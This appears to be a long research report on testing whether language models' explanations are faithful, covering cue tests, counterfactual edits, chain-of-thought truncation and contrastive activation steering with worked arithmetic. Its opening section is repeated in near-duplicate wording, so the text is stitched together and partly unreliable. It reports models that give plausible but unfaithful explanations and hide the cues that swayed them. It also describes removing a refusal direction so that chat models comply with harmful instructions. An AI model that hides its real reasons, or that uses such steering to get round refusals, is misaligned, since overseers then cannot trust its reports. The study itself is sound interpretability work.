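# Testing whether language models' explanations are faithful with contrastive activation steering

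## What a faithful explanation is and why outside tests fall short

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can readily write an explanation for its answer. The explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. Researchers can test for this inside the model with contrastive activation steering. They collect two groups of texts that differ in one respect, compare the internal numbers that the model computes for each group, and use the difference to push the computation one way or the other. They then check whether the answer and the explanation change as the explanation implies they should. Older, simpler tests use only the model's inputs and outputs.

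A small hiring experiment shows what such an outside test can detect. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, highly intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and had excellent problem-solving skills. Over 100 trials, the model picked the woman 74% of the time. It cited traits or skills in 85% of its explanations, age in 62%, and gender in none. The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. If age, traits and skills had decided the choice, the model should have kept picking the 26-year-old. Instead it picked the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations still cited traits, skills and age but never gender. One explanation credited the younger woman's problem-solving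 and another, after the swap, credited the older woman's experience, and each seems plausible when read alone.

### Faithful, plausible, correct

Most researchers start from the definition in Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), in which a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The nursing explanations were plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the attached explanation, and believes it gives the model's actual reasons.

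They also describe an imaginary system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of the input: random content words when the answer is right, and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using this system would make better decisions, because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the right answers, yet the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system decides. So neither a reader's approval of an explanation nor a reader's improved performance is evidence of faithfulness.

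Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. If a model gets a sum wrong because it dropped a carry, and says so, its explanation is faithful even though its answer is wrong. Conversely, nurses do need problem-solving skills, but that isn't evidence of why GPT-3.5 picked the woman. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that measurements of faithfulness should not use a task's known right answers. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation of a few sentences must lose information about the process it describes, so there is always some input for which the explanation does not match the process.

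In this report, an explanation is either a self-explanation or a chain of thought. A self-explanation is a justification that the model writes after giving its answer. It cannot have caused the answer, so it can only be an accurate or inaccurate report. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes self-explanations as easy to obtain and often convincing, which makes them popular. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. The model has this text in its context when it answers, so the text may be part of the process that produces the answer. It may also be post-hoc reasoning for an answer that was already settled before the model wrote the first sentence.

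### The main outside tests

One family of tests changes the question and checks whether the explanation mentions the change. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained an editor model to insert words that would flip another model's prediction. In one example, the task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The first sentence described a man in a black suit playing with his symphony, and the second read "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral", explaining that not all men are tall. When "blue" was inserted before "suit", the answer changed to "contradiction", which is reasonable because the man's suit is black. But the explanation was that a man is not a tall person, and it did not mention "blue". When Atanasova and colleagues pooled the editor's insertions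 with random ones, the worst-scoring setup on each of three datasets changed its answer without mentioning the inserted words on 37% to 59% of test items. These figures are for T5-base, a small model by present standards, so they are best treated as historical results.

A second approach plants a cue, a hint that points to a particular answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues put biased worked examples before a question. According to the summary in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the model's answers followed the bias while its chain of thought gave some other explanation. Later researchers measured how often models acknowledge the cue, meaning that the chain of thought reports its influence. *CRoS* (2026) keeps only questions that the model answers correctly without help, then inserts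 a cue that suggests a wrong answer. The acknowledgement rate is the share of switches to the cued answer in which the model acknowledges the cue. The remaining switches are called hidden cue use.

Lanham and colleagues kept the question fixed and altered the model's reasoning. On eight multiple-choice tasks, they cut off a 175-billion-parameter assistant model's chain of thought after each sentence and asked for an answer. They also inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the reasoning was probably post-hoc. The model's answers with and without a chain of thought differed less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the model was not simply benefiting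 from extra computation. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which makes a code hidden in the wording unlikely. A 13-billion-parameter model relied on its reasoning more than the 175-billion-parameter model did on seven of the eight tasks.

### More recent measurements

Acknowledgement rates in cue tests on newer models vary widely. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that an earlier evaluation by Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young tested six types of cue on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought and have parameters anyone can download. Across models, acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among cue types, it was lowest for what Young calls consistency hints, at 35.5%.

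For explanations without any planted cue, the broadest recent measurement is a kinder one. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, most of them about real records such as patients or employees. The idea is that a faithful explanation should help an observer guess what the model will do in a neighbouring case. Five other models played the observer, each guessing once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

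NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers go from 70% right to 79% right, for instance, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. All 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%. A model's own explanations also did better than those an outside model wrote for the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the model family. These results are modest evidence in favour of explanations.

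In the same data, between 5% and 15% of explanations failed badly, misleading all five observers. The smallest models were at the top of that range, and GPT-5.2 was at 7.7%. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The model in the nursing case, which was much older, failed in the same way.

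Developers have not settled on their own way to measure faithfulness. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 review of developers' disclosures, found no leading developer that reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

### What the outside tests leave open

An edit to a question rarely changes only one thing. Swapping "man" and "woman" in the nursing question also turns a 54-year-old man into a 54-year-old woman, and a reader (or a model) may infer a different career for her. Matton and colleagues assume that each factor can change while the others stay put, but concede that their method sometimes fails when factors go together. Atanasova and colleagues similarly worry that a word they insert might shift the model's focus to another part of the sentence, which might then determine the answer. They guess that this is rare but did not test it. Automatic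 edits can also produce nonsense. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method of Matton and colleagues to breast cancer records, some of the edited records were medically inconsistent.

Cue tests avoid much of this because the researcher knows exactly which cue was planted. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) observes that these tests plant one known cue and measure one predefined behaviour. They therefore tell us little about influences nobody thought to plant. Mayne and colleagues add that stronger models are swayed by cues less often, which leaves fewer cases to count.

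Researchers also disagree about what it means when a chain of thought omits a cue. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the chain of thought may be merely incomplete. They sampled 128 responses per question. When the cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 responses from Gemma-3-4b-it mentioned it was close to 90%. When the cue was in metadata or a pattern of black squares, sampling more responses barely raised that chance. So only some omissions look like simple incompleteness. I would not rely too heavily on the first result, since someone who reads one response doesn't see the other fifteen.

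## What a faithful explanation is and why outside tests fall short

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can produce an explanation for an answer as readily as the answer itself. The explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. Contrastive activation steering tests for this from inside the model. Researchers collect two groups of texts that differ in one respect, compare the internal numbers the model computes for each group, and use the difference to shift the model's computation toward one group or the other. They then check whether the answer and the explanation change as the explanation implies they should. Older, simpler tests use only the model's inputs and outputs.

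An outside test can catch explanations that leave out a factor behind the model's answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. One was a 54-year-old man, highly intelligent and compassionate. The other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and had excellent problem-solving skills. Over 100 trials, the model picked the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits or skills in 85% of cases and age in 62%, but never gender. The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. If age, traits and skills had determined the model's choices, it should have kept favoring the 26-year-old. Instead it picked the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations still cited traits, skills and age, and still never mentioned gender. Before the swap,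 one explanation credited the younger woman's problem-solving; after it, another credited the older woman's experience. Either would seem reasonable to a reader who saw only that one.

### Faithful, plausible, correct

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful interpretation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition that much later work uses. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The nursing explanations were plausible but unfaithful. They think this may be the worst combination, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the attached explanation, and believes it gives the model's actual reasons.

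They also describe an imaginary system that explains its answers by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People using this system would make better decisions because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the right answers, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system decides. So neither readers' approval of an explanation nor their improved performance is evidence of faithfulness.

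Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. A model that gets a sum wrong because it dropped a carry, and writes exactly that, has given a faithful explanation of a wrong answer. Conversely, nurses do need problem-solving skills, but that is no evidence of why GPT-3.5 picked the woman. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg tell researchers to keep the known right answers to a task out of any measurement of faithfulness. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation of a few sentences must leave out information about the process it describes, so a critic can always find some input where the explanation doesn't match the process.

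Two kinds of text count as explanations here. A self-explanation is a justification that the model writes after giving its answer. It cannot have caused the answer, so it can only be an accurate or inaccurate report of how the model reached it. Self-explanations are popular because, as *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) notes, they are easy to obtain and often convincing. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before its answer. The model takes this text as input when it answers, so the reasoning may help produce the answer, but it may also be post-hoc, written for an answer that was already determined before the reasoning began.

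### The main outside tests

One family of tests changes the question and checks whether the explanation mentions the change. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained an editor model to insert words that would flip another model's prediction. In one example, the task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The first sentence described a man in a black suit playing with his symphony, and the second read "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral", explaining that not all men are tall. When the editor inserted "blue" before "suit", the answer changed to "contradiction", which is reasonable because the suit was black, but the explanation said that a man is not a tall person and never mentioned "blue". Atanasova and colleagues then pooled the editor's insertions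 with random ones. In the worst-scoring setup on each of three datasets, 37% to 59% of test items had an insertion that flipped the answer but went unmentioned in the explanation. Those figures are for T5-base, a small model by present standards, and are now out of date.

Another approach plants a cue, a hint that points to a particular answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues put biased worked examples before a question. The model's answers followed the bias while its chain of thought gave some other explanation, according to the summary in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Later researchers turned this into a rate. *CRoS* (2026), for example, keeps only questions that the model answers correctly without help, then inserts a cue that suggests a wrong answer. Among the cases where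 the model switches to the cued answer, it measures the share in which the chain of thought acknowledges the cue's influence. The remaining cases are hidden cue use, in which the model gives the cued answer without mentioning the cue.

Lanham and colleagues kept the question fixed and altered the reasoning. Working with a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks, they cut the chain of thought off after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. They also inserted a mistake into one sentence and had the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the text, the text was probably post-hoc. The chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy,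 so the gains from reasoning were not simply due to extra computation. Paraphrasing the reasoning barely changed accuracy, which makes a code hidden in the wording unlikely.

### More recent measurements

Acknowledgement rates in cue tests on newer models vary widely. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that an earlier evaluation by Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young tested six types of cue on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write long chains of thought and have parameters anyone can download. Their acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

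For explanations without any planted cue, there is a broader and kinder measurement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, most of them about records of people such as patients or employees. The idea is that a faithful explanation should help an observer guess what the model will do in a neighbouring case. Five other models played the observer, each guessing once without the explanation and once with it. The score, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

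NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if observers improve from 70% to 79% correct, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. All 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%. A model's own explanations also did better than those an outside model wrote for the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the model family. These results are modest evidence in favour of explanations.

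The same data include some bad failures. Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers at once, with the smallest models at the top of that range and GPT-5.2 at 7.7%. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved, which repeats the failure in the nursing case in a much newer model.

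*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI evaluate chains of thought differently and that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

### What the outside tests leave open

An edit to a question rarely changes only one thing. Swapping "man" and "woman" in the nursing question also turns a 54-year-old man into a 54-year-old woman, and a reader (or a model) may infer a different career from that. Matton and colleagues assume that each factor can change without changing the others, and they concede that their method sometimes fails when factors are correlated. Atanasova and colleagues similarly worry that an inserted word might shift the model's focus to another part of the sentence, which might then determine the answer. They guess that this is rare but did not test it. Automatic edits can also produce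 nonsense, as when Mayne and colleagues applied Matton's method to breast cancer records and got medically inconsistent patients.

Cue tests avoid much of this, because the researcher knows exactly what went in. But as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) observes, they plant one known cue and measure one predefined behaviour, so they reveal little about influences nobody thought to plant. Mayne and colleagues add that cues sway stronger models less often, which leaves fewer cases to count. The results also depend on the classification method. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 responses gave acknowledgement rates spanning 12.9 percentage points.

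Researchers also disagree about what it means when a chain of thought omits a cue. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the explanation may be merely incomplete. They sampled 128 responses per question. When the cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, there was a nearly 90% chance that at least one of 16 responses from Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, mentioned it. Sampling more responses barely raised the chance of a mention when the cue was in metadata or a pattern of black squares. Only some omissions therefore seem to result from the model shortening its explanation. Even with the professor's opinion, someone who reads only one response gets no benefit from the other 15.

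Zaman and Srivastava also took chains of thought that had failed the cue test and replaced them with an ellipsis. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did. By the standard of Lanham and colleagues, those chains of thought had some effect on the answers, so the two tests give different results for the same text. Removing a chain of thought can show that the answer depends on it, but not that it describes what the answer depends on. Removal also can't test a self-explanation, because the model writes it after giving the answer.

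Nobody has access to a model's true reasoning process to compare an explanation with. Lanham and colleagues call this a key limitation of their own work, and both *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) and *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) start from the same problem. Outside tests therefore rely on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg state one of them, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This is a strong assumption. GPT-3.5 might favour women for a nursing job because its training text links nursing with women, or because later training pushed it towards choosing women in general. Either cause could produce the 74% and the 70%, but the two would need different fixes.

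### Inside the model

To look at the process itself, one needs a rough picture of the machinery. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers that arise along the way are the model's activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every token position has one running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. This is the residual stream. For a single position,

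h(next layer) = h(this layer) + what this layer adds

where h is the running vector. Part of what a layer adds comes from earlier positions, which is how information about a candidate's gender, mentioned near the start of a question, can reach the position where the answer appears. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token, picks one, and repeats the procedure with that token included.

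Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a researcher can add a vector too, and every later layer receives the altered stream. Choosing that vector depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a model represents many concepts as directions in activation space, and that a concept is more strongly present the further the activations extend along its direction. The hypothesis has known exceptions. If some direction represents "this candidate is a woman", adding a vector in that direction to the residual stream should affect the nursing decision without changing the question. Researchers estimate such directions from the model's activations on contrasting texts.

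Steering requires access to a model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on most of the leading commercial models. They can only send those models questions and read the replies, and Matton and colleagues designed their method to work within that limit.

### Four possible findings

However researchers intervene, they check whether a factor influenced the answer and whether the explanation names it. Matton and colleagues measure both. They define a factor's causal effect as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's distributions of answers before and after an edit to that factor. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. They define the explanation-implied effect as the share of explanations that present the factor as having mattered.

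One of their questions supplies all four combinations. A rich man and a low-income man sign up to help with a library bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model must say who is generally incompetent, and "undetermined" is one of the options.

| Finding | Example | Causal effect | Explanation-implied effect | Counts against the explanation? |
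|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated and influential | GPT-3.5: the tasks the men were doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | No |
| Stated but not influential | GPT-4o: the tasks the men were doing | 0.03 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Influential but unstated | GPT-4o: the men's wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Neither | GPT-3.5: the activity they signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | No |

An explanation that cites a reason with no influence makes a false claim about how the model reached the answer, and adding more detail would not correct that claim. Zaman and Srivastava's objection has some force when an explanation instead omits a real influence, because no explanation can list everything. An omission matters more when the influence is large and when a reader would want to know about it. GPT-4o's explanation left out wealth, the largest influence on its answer, and that is hard to excuse as brevity.

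The two faults should also be reported separately, because a single score can hide a fault. Matton and colleagues score each question by the correlation, across its factors, between a factor's causal effect on the model's answers and how often the model's explanations mention it. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake sale question, the highest of the three models they tested, although wealth had a causal effect of 0.28 on its answers and appeared in only 2% of its explanations.

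## How a steering vector is built from contrasting outputs

Researchers need a steering vector to test, without editing the question, whether wealth influenced the bake sale answer. A steering vector is a direction that they add to or remove from the residual stream. They usually compute it from a contrastive set, which is two groups of texts that differ in one property, by subtracting the average activation of one group from that of the other (the difference of means).

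### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, used the smallest possible contrastive set, a single pair of prompts. They ran "Love" through a language model, then "Hate", and subtracted the second set of activations from the first at one layer. They multiplied the difference by a chosen number and added it to the residual stream at the start of a new prompt. This changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Another vector, made from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt, raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90% at the best layer.

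Turner and colleagues hand-picked the love example. They tried different pairs until they found some that worked, and printed the most compelling of three completions. A vector built from a single pair is also noisy, because the two prompts differ in many ways besides the intended one.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), often cited in later papers as Rimsky et al., used hundreds of contrasting pairs instead of one. Its method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), has become standard. The paper tested CAA on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta.

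### The procedure

The first step is to choose a property and collect the two groups. Panickssery and colleagues chose seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of merit) and corrigibility (accepting changes to oneself). One corrigibility question is whether the model consents to using more slang, as its developers would like. Option A is yes and option B is no. They made two copies of each question, one ending in the letter of the corrigible answer and the other in the opposite letter. The copies are otherwise identical, so most of what they have in common cancels out in the subtraction. The letters differ, though, so if the corrigible answer were always A, the vector would also contain the difference between an A and a B.

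Next, the researchers run every text through the model and save the residual stream vector at a chosen layer and token position. Panickssery and colleagues used the position of the answer letter. The last token is a common choice because its vector can contain information from all the tokens before it, as *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains. But the best position varies. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the last prompt token for Qwen3-8B and the fifth from last for Llama-3.1-8B.

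They then average each group and subtract:

v = (average of h over the positive group) − (average of h over the negative group)

where h is the saved activation. With matched pairs, one can equally subtract within each pair and then average the differences, which gives the same v.

The length of v depends on the layer and the texts, so the same multiplier could mean a gentle push for one behaviour and a violent one for another. Researchers therefore often normalise the vector, dividing it by its own length to get a unit vector:

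u = v / ‖v‖

Panickssery and colleagues instead gave the vectors for all behaviours a common length but let that length vary between layers.

Researchers must also choose the layer and the steering coefficient, which sets how strongly the vector is applied. They should choose both on data that they use neither to build the vector nor to report the final result, because the best of many settings on a test set will look better than it is. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with coefficients of 1 and −1 on 50 held-out questions. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the smaller model, and layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the larger one. They tried other coefficients only after comparing the layers, and they acknowledge that this may have favoured the wrong layer, because each layer could have its own best coefficient.

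Finally, they intervene while the model generates text. To add the vector with coefficient c:

h′ = h + c·u

A negative c pushes the other way. To remove the activation's component along the vector:

h′ = h − (u·h)u

Here u·h is the dot product, which measures how far h extends in the direction u.

Adding a steering vector tests whether more of a property is enough to produce a behaviour. It shifts every activation by the same amount, however much of the property is already there. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as a major limitation of CAA, since the behaviour after steering then depends on the starting point as well as on the coefficient. Removing the vector, which tests whether the behaviour depends on the property, adjusts to how much of the property each activation contains. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that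 chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to comply when a refusal vector was removed at every layer and token position. Adding the same vector made them refuse harmless requests.

Papers also differ in where they add the vector, so interventions that use the same vector can still be quite different. Turner's group added it at the start of the prompt, while Panickssery and colleagues added it at every token after the user's prompt. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) added it only at the final token.

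Even a carefully paired contrastive set doesn't guarantee a vector that strengthens a behavior when added and weakens it when subtracted. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 57% to 83%, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 45%. But adding the sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 63% to 60%, when it should have raised it, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 56%.

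### A worked example

Three dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic, though real activations have thousands. Suppose the positive texts give the activations (2,1,0) and (4,1,2), and the negative texts give (0,1,0) and (2,1,−2).

Subtracting the negative average, (1,1,−1), from the positive average, (3,1,1), gives v = (2,0,2). The middle number of v is 0 because that number is the same in every text. Dividing v by its length, √8 or about 2.83, gives u, which is about (0.71, 0, 0.71).

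If the model's activation on a new question is (1,2,1), adding u with coefficient 2 gives about (2.41, 2, 2.41). Adding the original v with coefficient 2 would give (5,2,5), a much larger change, so a coefficient means little without the vector's length.

The dot product of u and the activation (1,2,1) is about 1.41. Multiplying u by that gives (1,0,1), the activation's component along u. Subtracting this component from the activation leaves (0,2,0), which has no component along u and the same middle number as before.

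Removal takes the activation to the level of the negative group only if the negative average has a component of zero along u, as it does in this example. If the first number were 5 higher in all four texts, v would be the same, but both groups would have large components along u. Removal would then push the activation well below either group, where the model's activations may rarely fall.

### Where the contrast comes from

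The arithmetic is the same for any texts, so what the vector represents depends on the contrastive set. Opposed prompts, like "Love" and "Hate", are the quickest to write, but using them assumes that reading about a property and displaying it involve the same direction, and that the property has an opposite. For properties without an obvious opposite, *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* instead subtracts the average activation over a sample of general training text.

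Templated completions, such as the A and B answers, give researchers much tighter control. But the researcher chose the answer, not the model, so the method presupposes that the model represents an answer put in its mouth much as it represents one of its own. There is some support for this. When Panickssery and colleagues supplied a sycophantic answer letter and let the model continue, it typically gave reasons for agreeing with the user, even where it would normally disagree. The behaviour did carry over into the text that followed. (This is also a neat example of a self-explanation for an answer that the model never chose.)

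The wording of the template has little effect on how well a vector steers. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt for each of 36 behaviours. The seven vectors for a given behaviour pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a vector is the one direction the model uses for a behaviour. Braun also found that steering was less reliable when the differences between individual positive and negative examples pointed in less similar directions.

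A third source is the model's own outputs, sorted by a judge, which is often another language model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* contrasts prompts the model refused with prompts it didn't. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the persona-vector method automates the process for personality traits, starting from only a written description of a trait. The model's own outputs are well suited to audits of explanations, which could, for example, contrast chains of thought that acknowledge a cue with chains of thought that don't. This works only if the model produces enough of both kinds and the judge sorts them correctly.

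It also gives up the tight matching of the templates. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. The difference of means is then

v = Σ (average strength of concept i in the positive group − average strength in the negative group) × direction i

with the sum running over every concept. Any concept that is more common in one group goes into the vector, whether or not the judge looked at it. If the chains of thought that acknowledge a cue also tend to be longer and more hesitant, v contains length and hesitation too. In the worked example, the first number might track acknowledgement and the third might track hesitation, and v gives them equal weight. Collecting more outputs averages away chance differences but leaves systematic ones in place.

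*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) built difference-of-means vectors for 500 concepts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, and the model to be steered, one of Google's Gemma models, wrote the negative ones. Each vector could therefore include some of the difference between GPT-4o-mini's style and Gemma's, as well as the concept.

The fourth source is optimisation. Researchers start with an arbitrary vector, add it to the activations, and use gradient descent to adjust it until the steered model assigns a high probability to the desired responses. This needs a good training objective and more computation than averaging, but it doesn't require a negative group, and incidental differences between examples don't automatically end up in the vector. However, gradient descent can produce any vector that leads to the right text, including one that works through a mechanism the model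 never uses on its own. That may not matter in an application, but it is a problem for an auditor, who wants to know what produced the model's ordinary answer.

### The response to dose

A steering vector may have no visible effect if its multiplier is too small, and it degrades the text if the multiplier is too large. Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers because both human readers and GPT-4 judged that larger ones made the writing worse. They suspect that adding the vector at every token lowers the largest multiplier they can use. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, every increase in the multiplier made the model follow its instructions less well, whichever steering method they used. As the multiplier rose, the target concept kept becoming more prominent when they steered at later layers, but at earlier layers it became more prominent at first and then less so.

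Between those extremes, the response has a regular shape. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe steering as a shift in the model's prior belief in a concept. In Bayesian reasoning, one starts with prior odds on a hypothesis and multiplies them by the strength of the evidence. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition. Their proposal is that examples in the prompt act as evidence, while steering adds a constant to the log odds whatever the prompt contains:

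log odds of the concept = b + a·c + g·N^(1−k)

Here b is the starting log odds, c is the steering coefficient and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The constants a, g and k come from fitting the formula to data, and k makes each additional example count for less.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a certain answer, and each unit of steering multiplies the odds by ten. One unit raises the chance to about 9%, two units to 50%, three to 91% and four to 99%. The log odds rise by the same amount with each unit, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve.

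Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model whether it would say certain things, such as statements a psychopath or moral nihilist might make, and measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They varied the coefficient and put up to 128 examples of the persona's answers in the prompt. The formula's predictions for coefficients left out of the fitting correlated with the model's average behaviour at 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples were needed for the model to adopt the persona at a given coefficient, with a correlation of 0.97.

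This is good evidence that moderate steering shifts the log odds by a roughly constant amount per unit, but I don't think it is much evidence that the model holds beliefs in any richer sense. The function that converts a model's scores for "Yes" and "No" into probabilities is itself S-shaped, so any change that moves the scores in proportion to the coefficient would produce a similar curve. The experiments also covered only two-way concepts and one way of building vectors.

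This pattern held only for coefficients between −3 and 3 for some personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for others. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, it had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the model may represent the concept in a non-linear way, their method may have missed the direction, or the model may not represent the concept.

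An auditor should therefore record the probability of each answer, not just whether the answer changed. In the example above, the first unit of steering makes the odds ten times higher, yet the model would still almost always give its original answer. Someone who counted only changed answers could easily conclude that the factor had no effect.

Researchers also need to keep the coefficient fixed when they compare cases. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, point out that choosing a coefficient for each vector requires sampling hundreds of steered responses. The benchmark *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tests whether steering still works under stress with the whole configuration fixed across scenarios.

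### How well difference of means works

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, is the best-known comparison of difference of means with other methods. It covers two tasks on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B: detecting whether a text contains a concept, and steering the model to work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction.

The detection score is the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it, so guessing would give 0.5. For steering, a language model rates each response from 0 to 2 on three things: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a response that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge but gets a zero for relevance or fluency scores zero overall.

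Other methods include sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break activations into thousands of features without labelled examples, and linear probes, which are classifiers trained to separate the two groups. The supervised steering vector and ReFT-r1 both use gradient descent. The supervised steering vector is trained to maximise the probability of the positive responses, while Wu and colleagues designed ReFT-r1 to learn detection and steering together.

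| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

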